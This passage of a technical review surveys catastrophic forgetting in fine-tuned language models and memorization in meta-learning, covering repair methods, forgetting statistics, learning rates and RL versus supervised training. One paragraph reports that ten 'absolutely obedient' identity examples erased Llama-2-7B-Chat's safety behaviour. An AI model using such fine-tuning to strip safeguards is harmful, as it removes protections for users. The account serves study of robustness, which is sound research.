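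The first 150 steps changed the weights in much the same directions as learning the old questions had, which suggests that they undid the earlier alignment. Later steps moved the weights in different directions, particularly in the bottom layers, nearest the input. Zheng and colleagues therefore froze the input embeddings and the bottom seven layers while the model learned about the new people, and stopped training once it answered more than 99% of the new questions correctly. It then answered 44% of the old questions correctly, compared with 11% after ordinary fine-tuning. Replaying a fifth of the old data gave 77%, so freezing protected only part of what the model still knew.

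Zheng and colleagues also fine-tuned three public models for one pass through a mathematics or programming dataset. The table shows the models' average scores on five general tests of academic knowledge, reasoning, trivia, reading and common sense.

| Model | Learning rate | Before | After mathematics | After code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 68.9 | 22.7 | 68.7 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 68.9 | 64.2 | 71.5 |
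| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 72.2 | 72.6 | 74.2 |
| Ministral-8B-Instruct | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 72.0 | 57.4 | 72.6 |

At the lower learning rate, training on code raised the average for all three models, while training on mathematics lowered it for two. The learning rate also mattered a great deal. At the higher rate, mathematics training cut Llama's score on yes-or-no reading questions from 84.3% to 8.8%. That is far below chance, so the model had probably stopped answering in the expected form, as Flan-T5-Base did after training on mathematics alone.

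The gain from training on code may also come partly from a change in how the model answers. Llama's score on the reasoning test rose from 52.9% to 66.5%, which accounts for its whole average gain at the lower rate, while its academic knowledge score barely changed. Freezing the bottom layer slightly raised Llama's average after training on mathematics, from 64.2 to 66.1.

### Function vectors

Jiang and colleagues looked inside models for the signal that identifies a task. They focused on attention heads, the components of a language model that carry information from earlier words to the current one. Their method has three steps:

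- Give the model prompts with several solved examples of a task, and record each head's average output at the last word.
- Shuffle the answers in the examples so that the model tends to fail. Then replace one head's output with its recorded average and measure how much the probability of the correct answer rises.
- Take the ten heads with the largest effect and add up their average outputs. The sum is the task's function vector.

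Adding this vector to the model's internal state steers the model towards the task, even when the prompt contains no examples.

Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned four chat models on several series of tasks and tracked the function vectors of four general tests. Scores tended to fall as a vector turned away from its original direction and to recover as it turned back. In one series, the vector's similarity to the original accounted for 87% of the variation in the score on HellaSwag, a test in which the model picks the most sensible ending to a passage. Some abilities came back without any repair. Llama2-7b-chat's score for counting objects dropped to 67% of its original level after the second task and reached 122% two tasks later, though the model may have learned something useful for counting from the later tasks.

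Adding the original function vector back raised HellaSwag scores by 7.3 points on average. Subtracting the vector of the newest task raised one model's score from 39.5 to 49.1. The subtraction is better evidence that the ability survived, because it uses only the fine-tuned model, while the original vector comes from the model before fine-tuning. Jiang and colleagues also tried five layers for the added vector and reported the best result, which probably makes that gain look somewhat larger than it is.

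Jiang and colleagues conclude that new functions overshadow old ones without overwriting them. But one of their results is hard to explain if the model merely mistakes the task. After a series of classification tasks, Llama2-7b-chat's HellaSwag score fell from 57.9% to 47.4% without examples in the prompt. With five solved examples, which should make the task easier to recognise, it fell from 58.9% to 24.2%, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four endings. They suggest that fine-tuning also distorted how the model infers a task from examples. If so, fine-tuning damaged the model's in-context learning, though it may have left its knowledge of sensible endings intact.

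### Fast suppression and slow loss

A forgotten ability can be only harder to reach early in fine-tuning and erased later. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) pretrained a small transformer on English and French passages, then fine-tuned it on English alone. The model stopped producing French well before step 100, but until about that step its internal states still distinguished coherent French sentences from word-scrambled versions. After that, the distinction faded. If French returned to the training data before about step 100, the model recovered it immediately. If French returned later, the model relearned it much less readily.

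Luo and colleagues studied the cause in models trained on an artificial grammar and then fine-tuned on text that used only some of its rules. Every batch of this text pushes the model to stop using the other rules, so the steps add up and the weights move a distance of roughly ηt in t steps, where η is the learning rate. The internal representations of those rules decay more slowly, because that decay comes from random differences between batches. These random steps partly cancel, so the distance grows only as η√t.

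The consistent push therefore moves the weights a given distance in time proportional to 1/η, where η is the learning rate, while the random drift takes time proportional to 1/η². Cutting the learning rate to a quarter makes the model take four times as long to stop using the old rules and sixteen times as long to lose its representations of them. Experiments at three learning rates matched this pattern.

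The fine-tuning text in these experiments only left things out, so the timing may differ when a model has to learn something new. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) concludes, mostly from models with up to 46 million weights, that a model can learn without forgetting only if it has enough capacity for both the old and the new material.

### Repair after training as evidence

If an ability returns after a repair that supplies none of the missing information, the fine-tuned weights must have kept it. A failed repair proves much less, because another method might work. In Sun and colleagues' experiments, for example, the first 20% of a rationale restored only part of the lost performance, but the strings found by search then brought back almost all the forgotten answers the researchers tested.

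Two repair methods from 2026 recover much of the lost performance, but both use information from outside the fine-tuned model. Abro and Tahir's filter uses the original weights but no training data. It calculates how fine-tuning changed each weight matrix, keeps only the strongest patterns in that change and adds them to the original matrix. In the most extreme case, fine-tuning Qwen3.5-4B on medical questions cut its score on school mathematics problems from 93.0% to 1.1%, and the filter recovered 87.6% of the loss. Across all the repaired models, scores on the fine-tuning tasks stayed at 97.3% of their pre-repair level.

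This shows that most of the damage could be separated from the new skill. It doesn't show that the medical model could still do mathematics, because the original weights may have supplied the ability. Going back to the original model would also recover everything that was lost, but it wouldn't show what the fine-tuned weights had kept.

*HyperRepair* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) leaves the fine-tuned weights unchanged and attaches a small side network that reads the model's internal states and corrects the last state before the output. A second network, trained on repairs of nine other fine-tuned models, generates the side network for each new model. This second network needs no data from the new model's domain, but it has learned from labelled examples of general tasks.

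Six fine-tuned models kept, on average, about 82% of the original models' general score, and the repair raised this to 93.4%. Some of the improvement is probably new learning, because a repaired Qwen2.5-7B scored 70.4% on one benchmark, compared with 51.4% before any fine-tuning. Recovery was also incomplete. Llama-3.1-8B originally scored 19.9% on a hard mathematics test. All three fine-tuned versions scored zero, then between 8.2% and 10.8% after repair. The rest of the ability may be gone, or this kind of side network may be unable to reach it.

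### Relearning and the right comparison

Researchers often take fast relearning as a sign that an ability survived. Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on ten examples that gave it a new identity as an absolutely obedient assistant, and its score on a safety test fell from 100% to 0%. Fine-tuning it on ten refusals of harmful requests then brought the score back to about 99%. The original safety training may well have survived, but refusing is a simple behaviour, and ten examples might also teach it to a model that never had any safety training. Without testing such a model, we can't tell how much of the recovery is due to the earlier training.

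Zhou (2026) made this kind of comparison for single facts in *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning*. Qwen2.5-1.5B learned invented facts, such as that the element of Myrorak is zoridium. In a control version, the model saw the same names and answers but never together. Both versions then trained on other material until the learned facts had partly faded. The model relearned these facts faster than the control version learned them, but the saving was only about 0.7 of a training update, or 18% of the just under four updates that a completely new fact took. Relearning a fact in three or four updates is therefore not by itself a sign of memory.

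Speech-recognition models also keep an advantage in relearning after a much more complete loss. In *Lost but not erased*, Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026) trained models on German and then switched them to French. Accuracy on German fell to 25.9%, close to the 25.4% they measured with scrambled input. When German training resumed, these models reached 70% accuracy in 14.3% fewer steps than models that had learned only French. They also needed 12.8% fewer steps than models that had learned English before French, so the advantage did not come just from having learned an extra language. The advantage shrank most when the researchers replaced the earliest layers with those of a French-only model. The surviving part was therefore probably low-level processing of speech sounds, and the models still had to relearn most of their German.

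## How much language models lose when specialised, and what predicts the loss

An ability that a model can no longer use is lost to its users, even if the weights still hold it. The size of the loss varies widely. In *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuning lowered scores for general capabilities, such as following instructions and understanding other languages, by 33.2 percentage points on average. Harmon and colleagues tested already released models and mostly found much smaller losses.

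### Counting lost answers

The simplest measure of forgetting is a fall in the average score, but a model that forgets ten answers and learns ten others keeps the same average. Harmon and colleagues therefore compare a model's answers to each question before and after training. They count answers that go from right to wrong as forgetting and answers that go from wrong to right as backward transfer, both as a share of all questions. For example, instruction tuning, which trains a model to carry out requests, raised the score of Qwen2.5 14B only from 69.7% to 71.3%, corrected for guessing, but 8.0% of the answers went from right to wrong and 8.9% from wrong to right.

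On a multiple-choice test, some answers change by luck. A model may guess right before training and wrong afterwards without having forgotten anything. To estimate how often this happens, Harmon and colleagues assume that a model either knows the answer or picks at random among k options. A random guess is wrong k − 1 times as often as it is right, so if accuracy before training is a_pre, the share of lucky answers is (1 − a_pre)/(k − 1). Multiplying this by the share of wrong answers after training gives the forgetting to expect from chance:

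F_chance = ((1 − a_pre)/(k − 1)) × (1 − a_post)

Suppose accuracy on a four-option test falls from 80% to 70%, and no wrong answer becomes right. Raw forgetting is 10 points. Before training, 20% of the answers were wrong, so about 6.7% of all answers were lucky guesses. After training, 30% are wrong, and 30% of 6.7% is 2%. Subtracting those 2 points from the raw figure leaves 8 points of forgetting. Harmon and colleagues report "about 6%", which doesn't follow from their formula.

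The correction is probably too small. It assumes that a question the model once guessed correctly is no more likely than any other to get a wrong answer later. But if the model is still guessing, it will be wrong three times out of four. A model that stayed at 80% accuracy and learned and forgot nothing could change 5% of its answers from right to wrong just by guessing again, and the formula would subtract only 1.3 points.

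In practice the error seems smaller, perhaps because models tend to repeat their guesses. Intellect-2, a 32-billion-weight model that further training had barely changed, showed 1.3% forgetting and 1.4% backward transfer. Harmon and colleagues found the same trends when they counted only questions where repeated runs agreed.

### Losses in released models

Harmon and colleagues tested almost 30 combinations of model and training on 12 public benchmarks, which they divided into nearly 100 smaller tests. They classify forgetting as low below 10%, moderate from 10% to 20%, and high above 20%. The table shows some of their models with 7 or 8 billion weights.

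| Training | Model | Forgetting | Backward transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Further pretraining on code | Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 7.6% | 6.2% |
| Further pretraining on mathematics | Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 12.9% | 6.3% |
| Instruction tuning | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8.2% | 11.0% |
| Instruction tuning | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 10.8% | 11.4% |
| Reasoning, small dataset | s1.1 7B | 7.7% | 9.1% |
| Reasoning, large mixed dataset | OpenThinker3-7B | 8.4% | 9.7% |
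| Reasoning, large code dataset | Nemotron Code Reasoning 7B | 17.7% | 6.7% |
| Reasoning, large mathematics dataset | OpenMath2 8B | 28.8% | 4.2% |

Forgetting was low to moderate in most common kinds of training, and the models often gained about as much as they lost. The models specialised in mathematics did worse. OpenMath2, which started with a corrected score of 54.5%, lost more than half of what it could originally answer.

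The largest losses were in a group of questions that Harmon and colleagues label "culture". OpenMath2 lost 49.9% of these answers, and a Llama model trained to imitate DeepSeek's R1 lost 29.0%. Llama 3.1 8B lost 25.3% even from ordinary instruction tuning. But the group contains only two tests, one about sports and one about film recommendations, so these losses are weak evidence about cultural knowledge in general. A change in how a model answers one of the two tests could account for much of the loss.

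Changes in the form of the answer explain some of the forgetting. Models trained on code sometimes put the answer inside a Python program, or replied with a number when the test required a letter. When Harmon and colleagues used another language model to pick out the intended answers, the apparent losses of the worst outliers shrank, but the overall trends stayed the same. The code-pretrained models also seemed to forget far more when the prompt contained only the question than when it included solved examples.

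Narrow training on harmless material can also weaken safety behaviour that a model learned earlier. Three models trained on mathematics or code lost between 12.3% and 19.5% of their answers on questions about safety, ethics and truthfulness.

### Heavier losses in sequential fine-tuning

An earlier study by Yun Luo, Zhen Yang and colleagues, first released in 2023, found heavier forgetting in models with 1 to 7 billion weights that were fine-tuned on a series of instruction tasks, one after another. According to Harmon and colleagues, scores on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, fell by about 10%, and forgetting grew worse as the models got larger. The gap between the two studies is wider than these figures show, because Luo and Yang's is a fall in the average score, in which any gains offset some of the losses, while Harmon and colleagues count every lost answer.

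The models in the two studies were trained very differently. Fine-tuning a model on one narrow task after another does nothing to preserve abilities the current task doesn't use. Developers of general models usually train on a mixture of many tasks, which can act as replay. They also check general benchmarks before a release and can discard a version that has lost too much. The models Harmon and colleagues tested had probably all passed a check like this, so the results show what careful developers achieve and may understate how much a model loses when someone fine-tunes one for the first time.

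Ki, Nam and colleagues (2026), in *CPR for LLMs*, measured how one ordinary round of fine-tuning on about 8,000 school mathematics problems changed models' scores. Gemma3-4B's average fell by 6.75 points on three general tests and rose by 12.55 points in mathematics. Llama3.1-8B lost 14.46 points on the general tests and gained 16.59 in mathematics, so training on a single narrow task can lower a model's general scores by about as much as it raises its scores in the new subject.

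Haque (2025), in *Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, fine-tuned twelve models on four small language tasks in turn, including judging sentiment and grammar. Phi-3.5-mini had a forgetting score of 0.02, and Qwen2.5-14B had a score of 0.935. These scores may be totals over the tasks rather than simple drops in accuracy, because one learning score in the same table is 1.12, and accuracy can't rise by more than 1. Haque measured forgetting from each model's best score during fine-tuning, so a model that learned more had more to lose. This may help explain why some of the larger models have such high forgetting scores.

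### Learning rate and model size

The learning rate is one of the better-supported predictors of forgetting. *SFT Doesn't Always Hurt General Capabilities* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that a smaller learning rate can greatly reduce the loss of general ability while the model learns its new domain about equally well. Similarly, in experiments by Zheng and colleagues, cutting the learning rate to a quarter prevented most of the forgetting when Llama-3-8B-Instruct trained on mathematics. In the quadratic formula, a smaller learning rate keeps Δθ small, and a pretrained model often needs only a small change to do well in the new domain.

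Published losses are hard to compare because they depend partly on the learning rate. A study that fine-tunes at a high learning rate may report severe forgetting after training on a task that the model could have learned with little forgetting at a lower rate.

Among the released models, larger ones generally forgot less. In the s1.1 family, which learned reasoning from a small dataset, forgetting fell from 7.7% at 7 billion weights to 5.3% at 14 billion and 3.9% at 32 billion. Further pretraining on code showed no steady trend, with forgetting of 6.8%, 7.6%, 8.0% and 6.4% as the models grew from 3 to 32 billion weights.

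In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained Qwen2.5 models with 3, 7 and 14 billion weights on the same chemistry questions under many settings, and plotted each model's accuracy on chemistry against its scores on earlier abilities. The larger models started with better general scores, but all three lost a substantial part of those scores in reaching high accuracy on chemistry.

Both results can be right. The s1.1 models learned from a stronger model's reasoning, and a 32-billion-weight model probably had less to learn from it than a 7-billion-weight one. If the larger model changed less, it would also forget less. Shenfeld and colleagues instead compared how much each model lost for a given gain, and found no clear advantage to size. Luo and Yang found that larger models forget more, but they studied an older generation of models and a long series of tasks, so their finding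 may not apply to either setting.

### Amount and kind of data

Harmon and colleagues found that reasoning training on small datasets caused little forgetting in any group of questions. Training on large datasets had no consistent effect, and the mix of subjects seemed to matter more than the quantity of data. For example, of two reasoning models that both started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Nemotron Code Reasoning 7B lost 17.7% of its answers after training on code, while OpenThinker3-7B lost 8.4% after training on a broader mixture. The developers also used different amounts of data and training settings, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of breadth.

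A small dataset can still do noticeable damage in some subjects. *SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026) reports what happened when Llama3-8B-Instruct trained on LIMO, a small set of mathematics problems with worked solutions. Its performance on a harder version of MMLU fell in every subject, but very unevenly:

| Subject | Change in performance |
|---|---|
| Engineering | −11.97% |
| Physics | −5.70% |
| Chemistry | −5.39% |
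| Law | −3.72% |
| Mathematics | −0.89% |
| History | −0.26% |
| Business | −0.12% |

Here engineering, physics and chemistry lost the most, while history, which is further from mathematics, hardly changed. In Qwen2.5-Math, by contrast, the humanities lost the most. Engineering, physics and chemistry were also the three worst subjects for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct after the same training. They involve a lot of calculation, so the new way of working through problems may have interfered with the old one. Similarity between subjects can therefore increase forgetting, as in the linear models of Evron and colleagues, where tasks interfered most when their inputs partly overlapped.

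### Distance from the original model

A large change in a model's weights doesn't necessarily cause much forgetting. Harmon and colleagues measured the length of the weight change as a share of the length of the original weights. It was 87% for Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, about 20% for OpenThinker3-7B and 1.8% for the first OpenThinker-7B. The models whose weights changed more forgot less, at 7.6%, 8.4% and 12.6% respectively, but three models with different training can't establish a rule. The quadratic formula allows for a large change with little forgetting, because the damage depends on the direction of the change as well as its length.

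Shenfeld and colleagues propose measuring the change in the model's answers instead. They use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, which compares two probability distributions. If the original model gives answer y to question x with probability π₀(y|x), and the fine-tuned model gives it with probability π(y|x), the divergence is

KL(π₀ ‖ π) = Σ_y π₀(y|x) log(π₀(y|x)/π(y|x))

The KL divergence between the original and fine-tuned models is zero if both give every answer with the same probability, and it grows as their probabilities differ more. It becomes especially large if the fine-tuned model almost never gives an answer that the original gave often. Shenfeld and colleagues average it over questions from the new task, so measuring it requires no data from earlier tasks.

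Suppose a question has two correct answers and the original model gives each half the time. One fine-tuned model gives the first answer 60% of the time and the second 40%, while another splits them 99% and 1%. Both models are always right, but the divergence from the original is 0.02 for the first model and 1.61 for the second. Shenfeld and colleagues predict that the second model will have forgotten more of its other abilities.

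The researchers tested this on a small network that they could train to completion hundreds of times. They first trained it to recognise clothes and to tell even digits from odd ones. Any even digit counted as a correct answer for an image of an even digit, so the network could solve the task in many ways. They then trained it on digits alone and measured how much it forgot about clothes.

For each possible predictor, they fitted a curve and calculated R², the share of the variation in forgetting that the curve accounts for.

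| Predictor | R² |
|---|---|
| KL divergence from the original to the new model | 0.96 |
| KL divergence in the other direction | 0.93 |
| Change in internal activations | 0.52–0.55 |
| Change in weights | 0.34–0.58 |

The same curve fitted networks trained on different sets of labels and with different methods. Similarly, individual training steps that changed the answers about digits more tended to point more directly towards a higher loss on clothes.

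The relationship was weaker in language models, with an R² of 0.71. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute this to noise in their estimates, but other causes could also contribute. They also have no explanation for why a larger change on the new task should damage old abilities.

KL divergence on the new task can't fully explain forgetting, because two models could behave identically on that task and differently on others. Replay, which mixes older material into the training data, is designed to produce such a difference. In the Flan-T5 experiment, adding language-inference examples preserved the model's language-inference ability without changing its mathematics score. Shenfeld and colleagues compared methods that trained only on the new task, so their rule may not hold for replay.

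### Why reinforcement learning may stay closer

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), a model learns to reproduce example answers written by people or by another model. In reinforcement learning (RL), it produces its own answers, and training makes the ones that earn a high reward more likely. Shenfeld and colleagues argue that learning from its own answers keeps the model closer to where it started than SFT does.

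Suppose a model gives one correct answer 60% of the time, another correct answer 20% of the time and a wrong answer the remaining 20%. Removing the wrong answers while keeping the correct ones in the same proportion gives 75% and 25%. Of all the models that are always right, this one is closest to the original, as measured by the divergence from the new model to the old. But if the examples for supervised fine-tuning always use the second correct answer, training will push that answer towards 100%, even though the model already gave the other correct answer more often.

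Shenfeld and colleagues prove that a basic form of RL converges to this closest solution, but only under conditions that neural networks do not generally meet. The theorem also uses the KL divergence in the opposite direction from the one that best predicted forgetting, although both directions predicted it well in the small network.

To test the idea on language models, they trained Qwen2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and software tool use. Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (RL) used the same questions. The example answers for supervised fine-tuning came from DeepSeek's R1 for mathematics and OpenAI's GPT-4o for chemistry. RL used only a right-or-wrong signal, with no penalty for moving away from the original model. As accuracy on the new task rose, RL left scores on six other benchmarks almost unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning lowered them substantially.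 The gap was widest for mathematics.

Shenfeld and colleagues also compared the models' internal representations of unrelated Wikipedia paragraphs with the original model's. On a scale where 1 means the same pattern of similarities between paragraphs, models trained with RL scored 0.94 and those trained with supervised fine-tuning scored 0.56, although both had reached similar accuracy on the new task. This makes it less likely that supervised fine-tuning had merely changed the format of the models' answers.

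Unlike supervised fine-tuning, RL trains on the model's own answers and makes the wrong ones less likely. To separate these two effects, the researchers used the chemistry questions to test a version of RL that learned only from correct answers, and it caused about as little forgetting as ordinary RL. A method that learned from other models' right and wrong answers caused about as much forgetting as supervised fine-tuning. RL's advantage therefore seems to come from training on the model's own answers.

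Supervised fine-tuning can cause as little forgetting as RL with the right examples. In the small network, training on labels that stayed as close as possible to the original model's answers caused less forgetting than RL. Training on the outputs of a network trained with RL gave about the same result as RL.

### The comparison in practice

Harmon and colleagues found no systematic difference between training with RL and training by imitation. In their closest comparison, which used two models built from Qwen2.5 32B, Alibaba's RL-trained QwQ-32B forgot 5.4% of its answers and a model trained to imitate DeepSeek's R1 forgot 6.0%. Models trained with RL were at both ends of the range, with Intellect-2 forgetting 1.3% and Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct forgetting 21.4%, mainly because the latter followed the prompt poorly and sometimes produced random text in several languages.

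Shenfeld and colleagues offer better evidence about the training method, because they kept the starting model and the questions the same. The models Harmon and colleagues compared also differ in data, size and training length, which could easily hide a moderate effect of the method. But their result suggests that RL does not guarantee low forgetting, and that the choice of data may matter more.

The controlled comparison may also exaggerate the advantage of RL. Shenfeld and colleagues ran supervised fine-tuning at learning rates from 1 × 10⁻⁵ to 9 × 10⁻⁵, all above the 5 × 10⁻⁶ at which Zheng and colleagues saw much less forgetting, though in larger models. A lower learning rate might have closed part of the gap. The example answers also came from models whose style probably differs from Qwen's, so some of the forgetting may come from learning to write like another model.

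Phan, Yang and colleagues warn in *Beyond Reasoning Gains* that long RL training can also cause forgetting if no measure is used to keep the model close to its earlier behaviour. They found that open-source reasoning models had got worse at core abilities such as perception.

Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) compared training methods across several domains and model families, using models with up to 80 billion weights. Instruction fine-tuning changed the models most. Preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour the better of two answers, changed them less and sometimes restored part of what they had lost. The largest changes were in robustness and default behaviour, which tests of factual knowledge can easily miss.

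## What a model fails to learn when all its training tasks are alike

Narrow meta-training can limit even a model that has forgotten nothing. Meta-training lowers the average query loss over the training tasks, so the model's weights can store whatever those tasks have in common, and the model never has to infer it from a support set. The model then learns similar tasks faster, but it may be unable to learn a task that breaks the pattern.

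### Storing a constant

Suppose every task is to predict

y = ax₁ + bx₂

and in training a varies from task to task while b is always 1. A model that has stored b = 1 can learn a new task from one example. If a = 2, the input (1, 1) gives 3. The model subtracts the stored 1, infers that a = 2, and is then right for every input.

The same model is now given a task with a = 2 and b = −1. Its one support example is the input (1, 1) with output 1, so the model infers that a = 0. It then predicts 0 for the input (1, 0), where the answer is 2, and 1 for the input (0, 1), where the answer is −1. The model fits its support example perfectly, so the support set doesn't reveal the mistake.

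More examples do not help if the model can only adjust a. Adding the example (1, 0), with the answer 2, produces the compromise a = 1, which is wrong by 1 on both examples. With many varied examples the model might reach the correct a, but it would still output 1 instead of −1 for the input (0, 1). A model that could adjust both coefficients would learn a = 2 and b = −1 from the first two examples.

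Because of the stored assumption, the model needs one fewer example on the training distribution but fails outside it. The saving can be much larger when tasks share more. If tasks have 100 coefficients and only five vary, a model that has stored the other 95 needs five examples instead of 100, as long as the answers contain no noise, but any of those 95 stored values could be wrong in a new domain. The same trade-off applies to transformers that learn from examples in their input. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, describes something similar in agents trained by trial and error: storing what the training environments share speeds up adaptation to similar ones, but agents that adapt through a memory have difficulty generalising between tasks.

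Storing b = 1 is the best possible solution to the training problem. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) explains that a model with the lowest possible average loss makes the same predictions as Bayesian inference with the training task distribution as its prior (its starting probabilities). Here the prior gives b = 1 a probability of 100%, so every other value starts at zero, and Bayes' rule cannot raise a probability from zero. *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (2020) found that trained networks came close to this ideal on several prediction and gambling tasks, both in their behaviour and in how they computed their answers. No known theorem guarantees that training will get this close, according to *Meta-Learned Models of Cognition* (2023), but in practice it often does.

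Adding any number of tasks with b = 1 would therefore change nothing, but adding a few with a different b could change a lot. Suppose b is −1 in 1% of the training tasks, and a is equally likely to take any of a wide range of values. After seeing that (1, 1) gives 3, an ideal learner would predict 0.98 for (0, 1) instead of 1, so the rare tasks would barely reduce its accuracy when b = 1. On a task with a = 2 and b = −1, it would at first make nearly the same mistake as before, but the second example would rule out b = 1, and it would then get everything right. A real network might not learn so much from 1% of its tasks, and even the ideal learner would fail on tasks with b = 5.

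### How training decides what to store

Ordinary MAML cannot keep b at 1 in a model this small, because a gradient step on the input (1, 1) changes a and b by the same amount. Larger networks have more capacity to separate what varies across tasks from what doesn't. *On the Subspace Structure of Gradient-Based Meta-Learning* (2022) found that the weights methods like MAML reach after adapting to different tasks lie in a restricted subspace, which reflects how the training tasks vary.

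Some methods explicitly separate the groups of weights that adapt to each task from those that all tasks share. Lee and Choi (2018), in *Gradient-Based Meta-Learning with Learned Layerwise Metric and Subspace*, used meta-training to learn this separation. The number of directions available for adaptation reflected the complexity of the tasks.

von Oswald, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Learning where to learn*, gave every weight its own switch. During meta-training, their method, sparse-MAML, compares the gradient on the support set with the gradient on the query set after adaptation. If the two tend to have opposite signs for some weight, changing that weight on the support set makes the query answers worse, and the method switches its adaptation off.

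In the two-coefficient example, this rule would freeze b. Suppose b starts at 1 and a at its average value, and x₁ and x₂ are unrelated in the query set. A step on (1, 1) moves both coefficients, though only a needs to move. The query gradient then pushes b back towards 1 and continues to push a in the same direction, so b's switch turns off and a's stays on. With a suitable learning rate, one step then gives the exact value of a. The rule can't detect that b might differ in another domain.

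### Ignoring the support set

A model can go further and store the answers to whole tasks. *Meta-Learning without Memorization* (Yin, Tucker and colleagues, 2019) calls this the memorization problem. It can arise when a query input reveals which training task it belongs to, because the model can then recall the right answer without using the support set. When memorization is complete, changing the support set does not affect the model's predictions.

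They tested this on tasks in which a network had to predict how far the object in a picture had been turned from its reference position. Each task included 15 support pictures labelled with the correct angles. For an unfamiliar object, the network needs these labelled pictures because nothing else shows the reference position. But it can memorise the reference positions of the 50 training objects, recognise the object in each query picture and ignore the support pictures.

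Yin and colleagues tested MAML and a conditional neural process (CNP), which condenses the support set into a list of numbers and passes it to the network that answers the queries. With the angles rescaled to run from 0 to 10, the mean squared error on 15 new objects was 5.39 for MAML and 8.48 for the CNP. Always guessing 5 would give an error of about 8.3 if the angles were evenly spread, so the CNP seems to have learned nothing useful about new objects.

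Some training runs produced models that memorised, and others produced models that adapted. The memorising models had lower training error, so choosing the model that did best on the training tasks would have wrongly selected one that memorised.

Their remedy adds a penalty for information stored in the weights. Memorising 50 reference positions takes more information than learning to read a reference position off the support set, so a high enough price on information should favour adapting. They replace each penalised weight with a random number that has a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and add to the query loss

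β Σ ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²)

summed over those weights, where β sets the strength of the penalty. A weight with μ = 0 and σ = 1 is pure noise and costs nothing. A weight with μ = 1 and σ = 0.1 holds a fairly precise value and costs about 2.3. The penalty covers only weights that do not take part in adapting to a task, so the model can still use the support set freely.

With the penalty, MAML's error fell from 5.39 to 2.26 and the CNP's from 8.48 to 2.89. Weight decay, a standard method that keeps weights small, reduced the CNP's error only to 6.86. If the penalty's strength, β, is too small, the model still memorises, and if it is too large, the weights cannot hold the information the task requires. An earlier version of the penalty, which limited the information in the network's internal signals instead of its weights, worked less reliably. Yin and colleagues suspect that the network could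 still compute the answer from memory and pass it on within that limit, because an angle contains little information.

In image classification, researchers usually guard against memorization by changing the class labels from one episode to the next. Yin and colleagues instead gave each class a permanent label. On Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters from 50 alphabets, MAML then got 99.2% of the training answers right before adapting to the support set. On new characters, it scored 7.8% after adapting, compared with 5% for guessing among 20 classes.

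| Test with permanent labels | MAML | MAML with penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Omniglot, 20 classes, 1 example each | 7.8% | 83.3% |
| Omniglot, 20 classes, 5 examples each | 50.7% | 94.1% |
| miniImageNet, 5 classes, 1 example each | 26.3% | 43.6% |
| miniImageNet, 5 classes, 5 examples each | 41.6% | 53.8% |

On miniImageNet, the penalty mainly restores lost accuracy. Giving each query the label of the most similar support image scored 41.1% with one example per class and 51.0% with five, only two or three points lower than with the penalty. Changing the labels between episodes is simpler, but it makes no sense when the answers have a fixed meaning. Yin and colleagues give the example of a system that suggests medication from a patient's symptoms and past responses to drugs. Assigning random drugs to symptoms would make the task meaningless. *Meta-Regularization by Enforcing Mutual-Exclusiveness*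 (Pan, Rajak and Shrivastava, 2021) proposes another penalty for such cases.

More training tasks should also make memorising harder, because the weights would have to store more answers. Yin and colleagues prove an upper bound on the error on new tasks that tightens as the number of training tasks grows, but their pose experiment used only 50 objects, so it doesn't show how many tasks would be enough. Adding more domains would not necessarily help, because a network that can tell a chair from an aeroplane can memorise the reference positions of both.

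An easy test for memorisation is to give the model the wrong support set. *Context Channel Capacity* (2026) did this with models that receive a description of the current task from a separate source. One model, CFlow, was exactly as accurate with the wrong description as with the right one. Replacing its meta-learned starting weights with random ones cut its accuracy by about 40 points, to 52.4%, so the information about the tasks was in those weights. Another model's accuracy fell from 98.8% to 1.2% with the wrong description, well below the 10% expected from guessing, presumably because the model followed that description.

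Models do not always memorise when they could. *Probing Memorization of Tabular In-Context Learning* (2026) fine-tuned models that fill in tables from example rows in their input. It found signs of memorised fine-tuning data in 12.0% of runs in one setting, and in no runs when the model could deduce the answer from the example rows.

### Adapting only the output layer

A model that does use its support set may still change very little in response to it. In *Rapid Learning or Feature Reuse?*, Raghu et al. (2019) asked whether MAML learns new features for each new task or reuses existing ones. They first trained MAML as usual on miniImageNet, but let only the output layer adapt at test time. They then tried ANIL ("almost no inner loop"), which adapts only the output layer during training as well. Finally, they removed the output layer from ANIL's trained network and classified each query by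 how similar its features were to those of the support images.

| What adapts to a new task | 1 example per class | 5 examples per class |
|---|---|---|
| All layers (MAML) | 46.9% | 63.1% |
| Output layer, at test time only | 46.3% | 61.0% |
| Output layer, in training and testing (ANIL) | 46.7% | 61.5% |
| Nothing; compare features directly | 48.0% | 62.2% |

MAML hardly changed the features when it was free to change them. The similarity of each lower layer's output before and after adaptation was above 0.9, where 1 means identical, while the output layer's was below 0.5. But the features did have to come from training, since comparing images by the features of an untrained network gave only 32.9% and 43.2% accuracy.

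In this kind of learner, the features correspond to the stored b and the output layer to the adjustable a. The experiment shows that MAML doesn't need to change its features on tasks like the training ones. It leaves open whether MAML can change them on unfamiliar tasks, because Raghu and colleagues mainly used Omniglot and miniImageNet and left more varied collections such as *Meta-Dataset* for later work.

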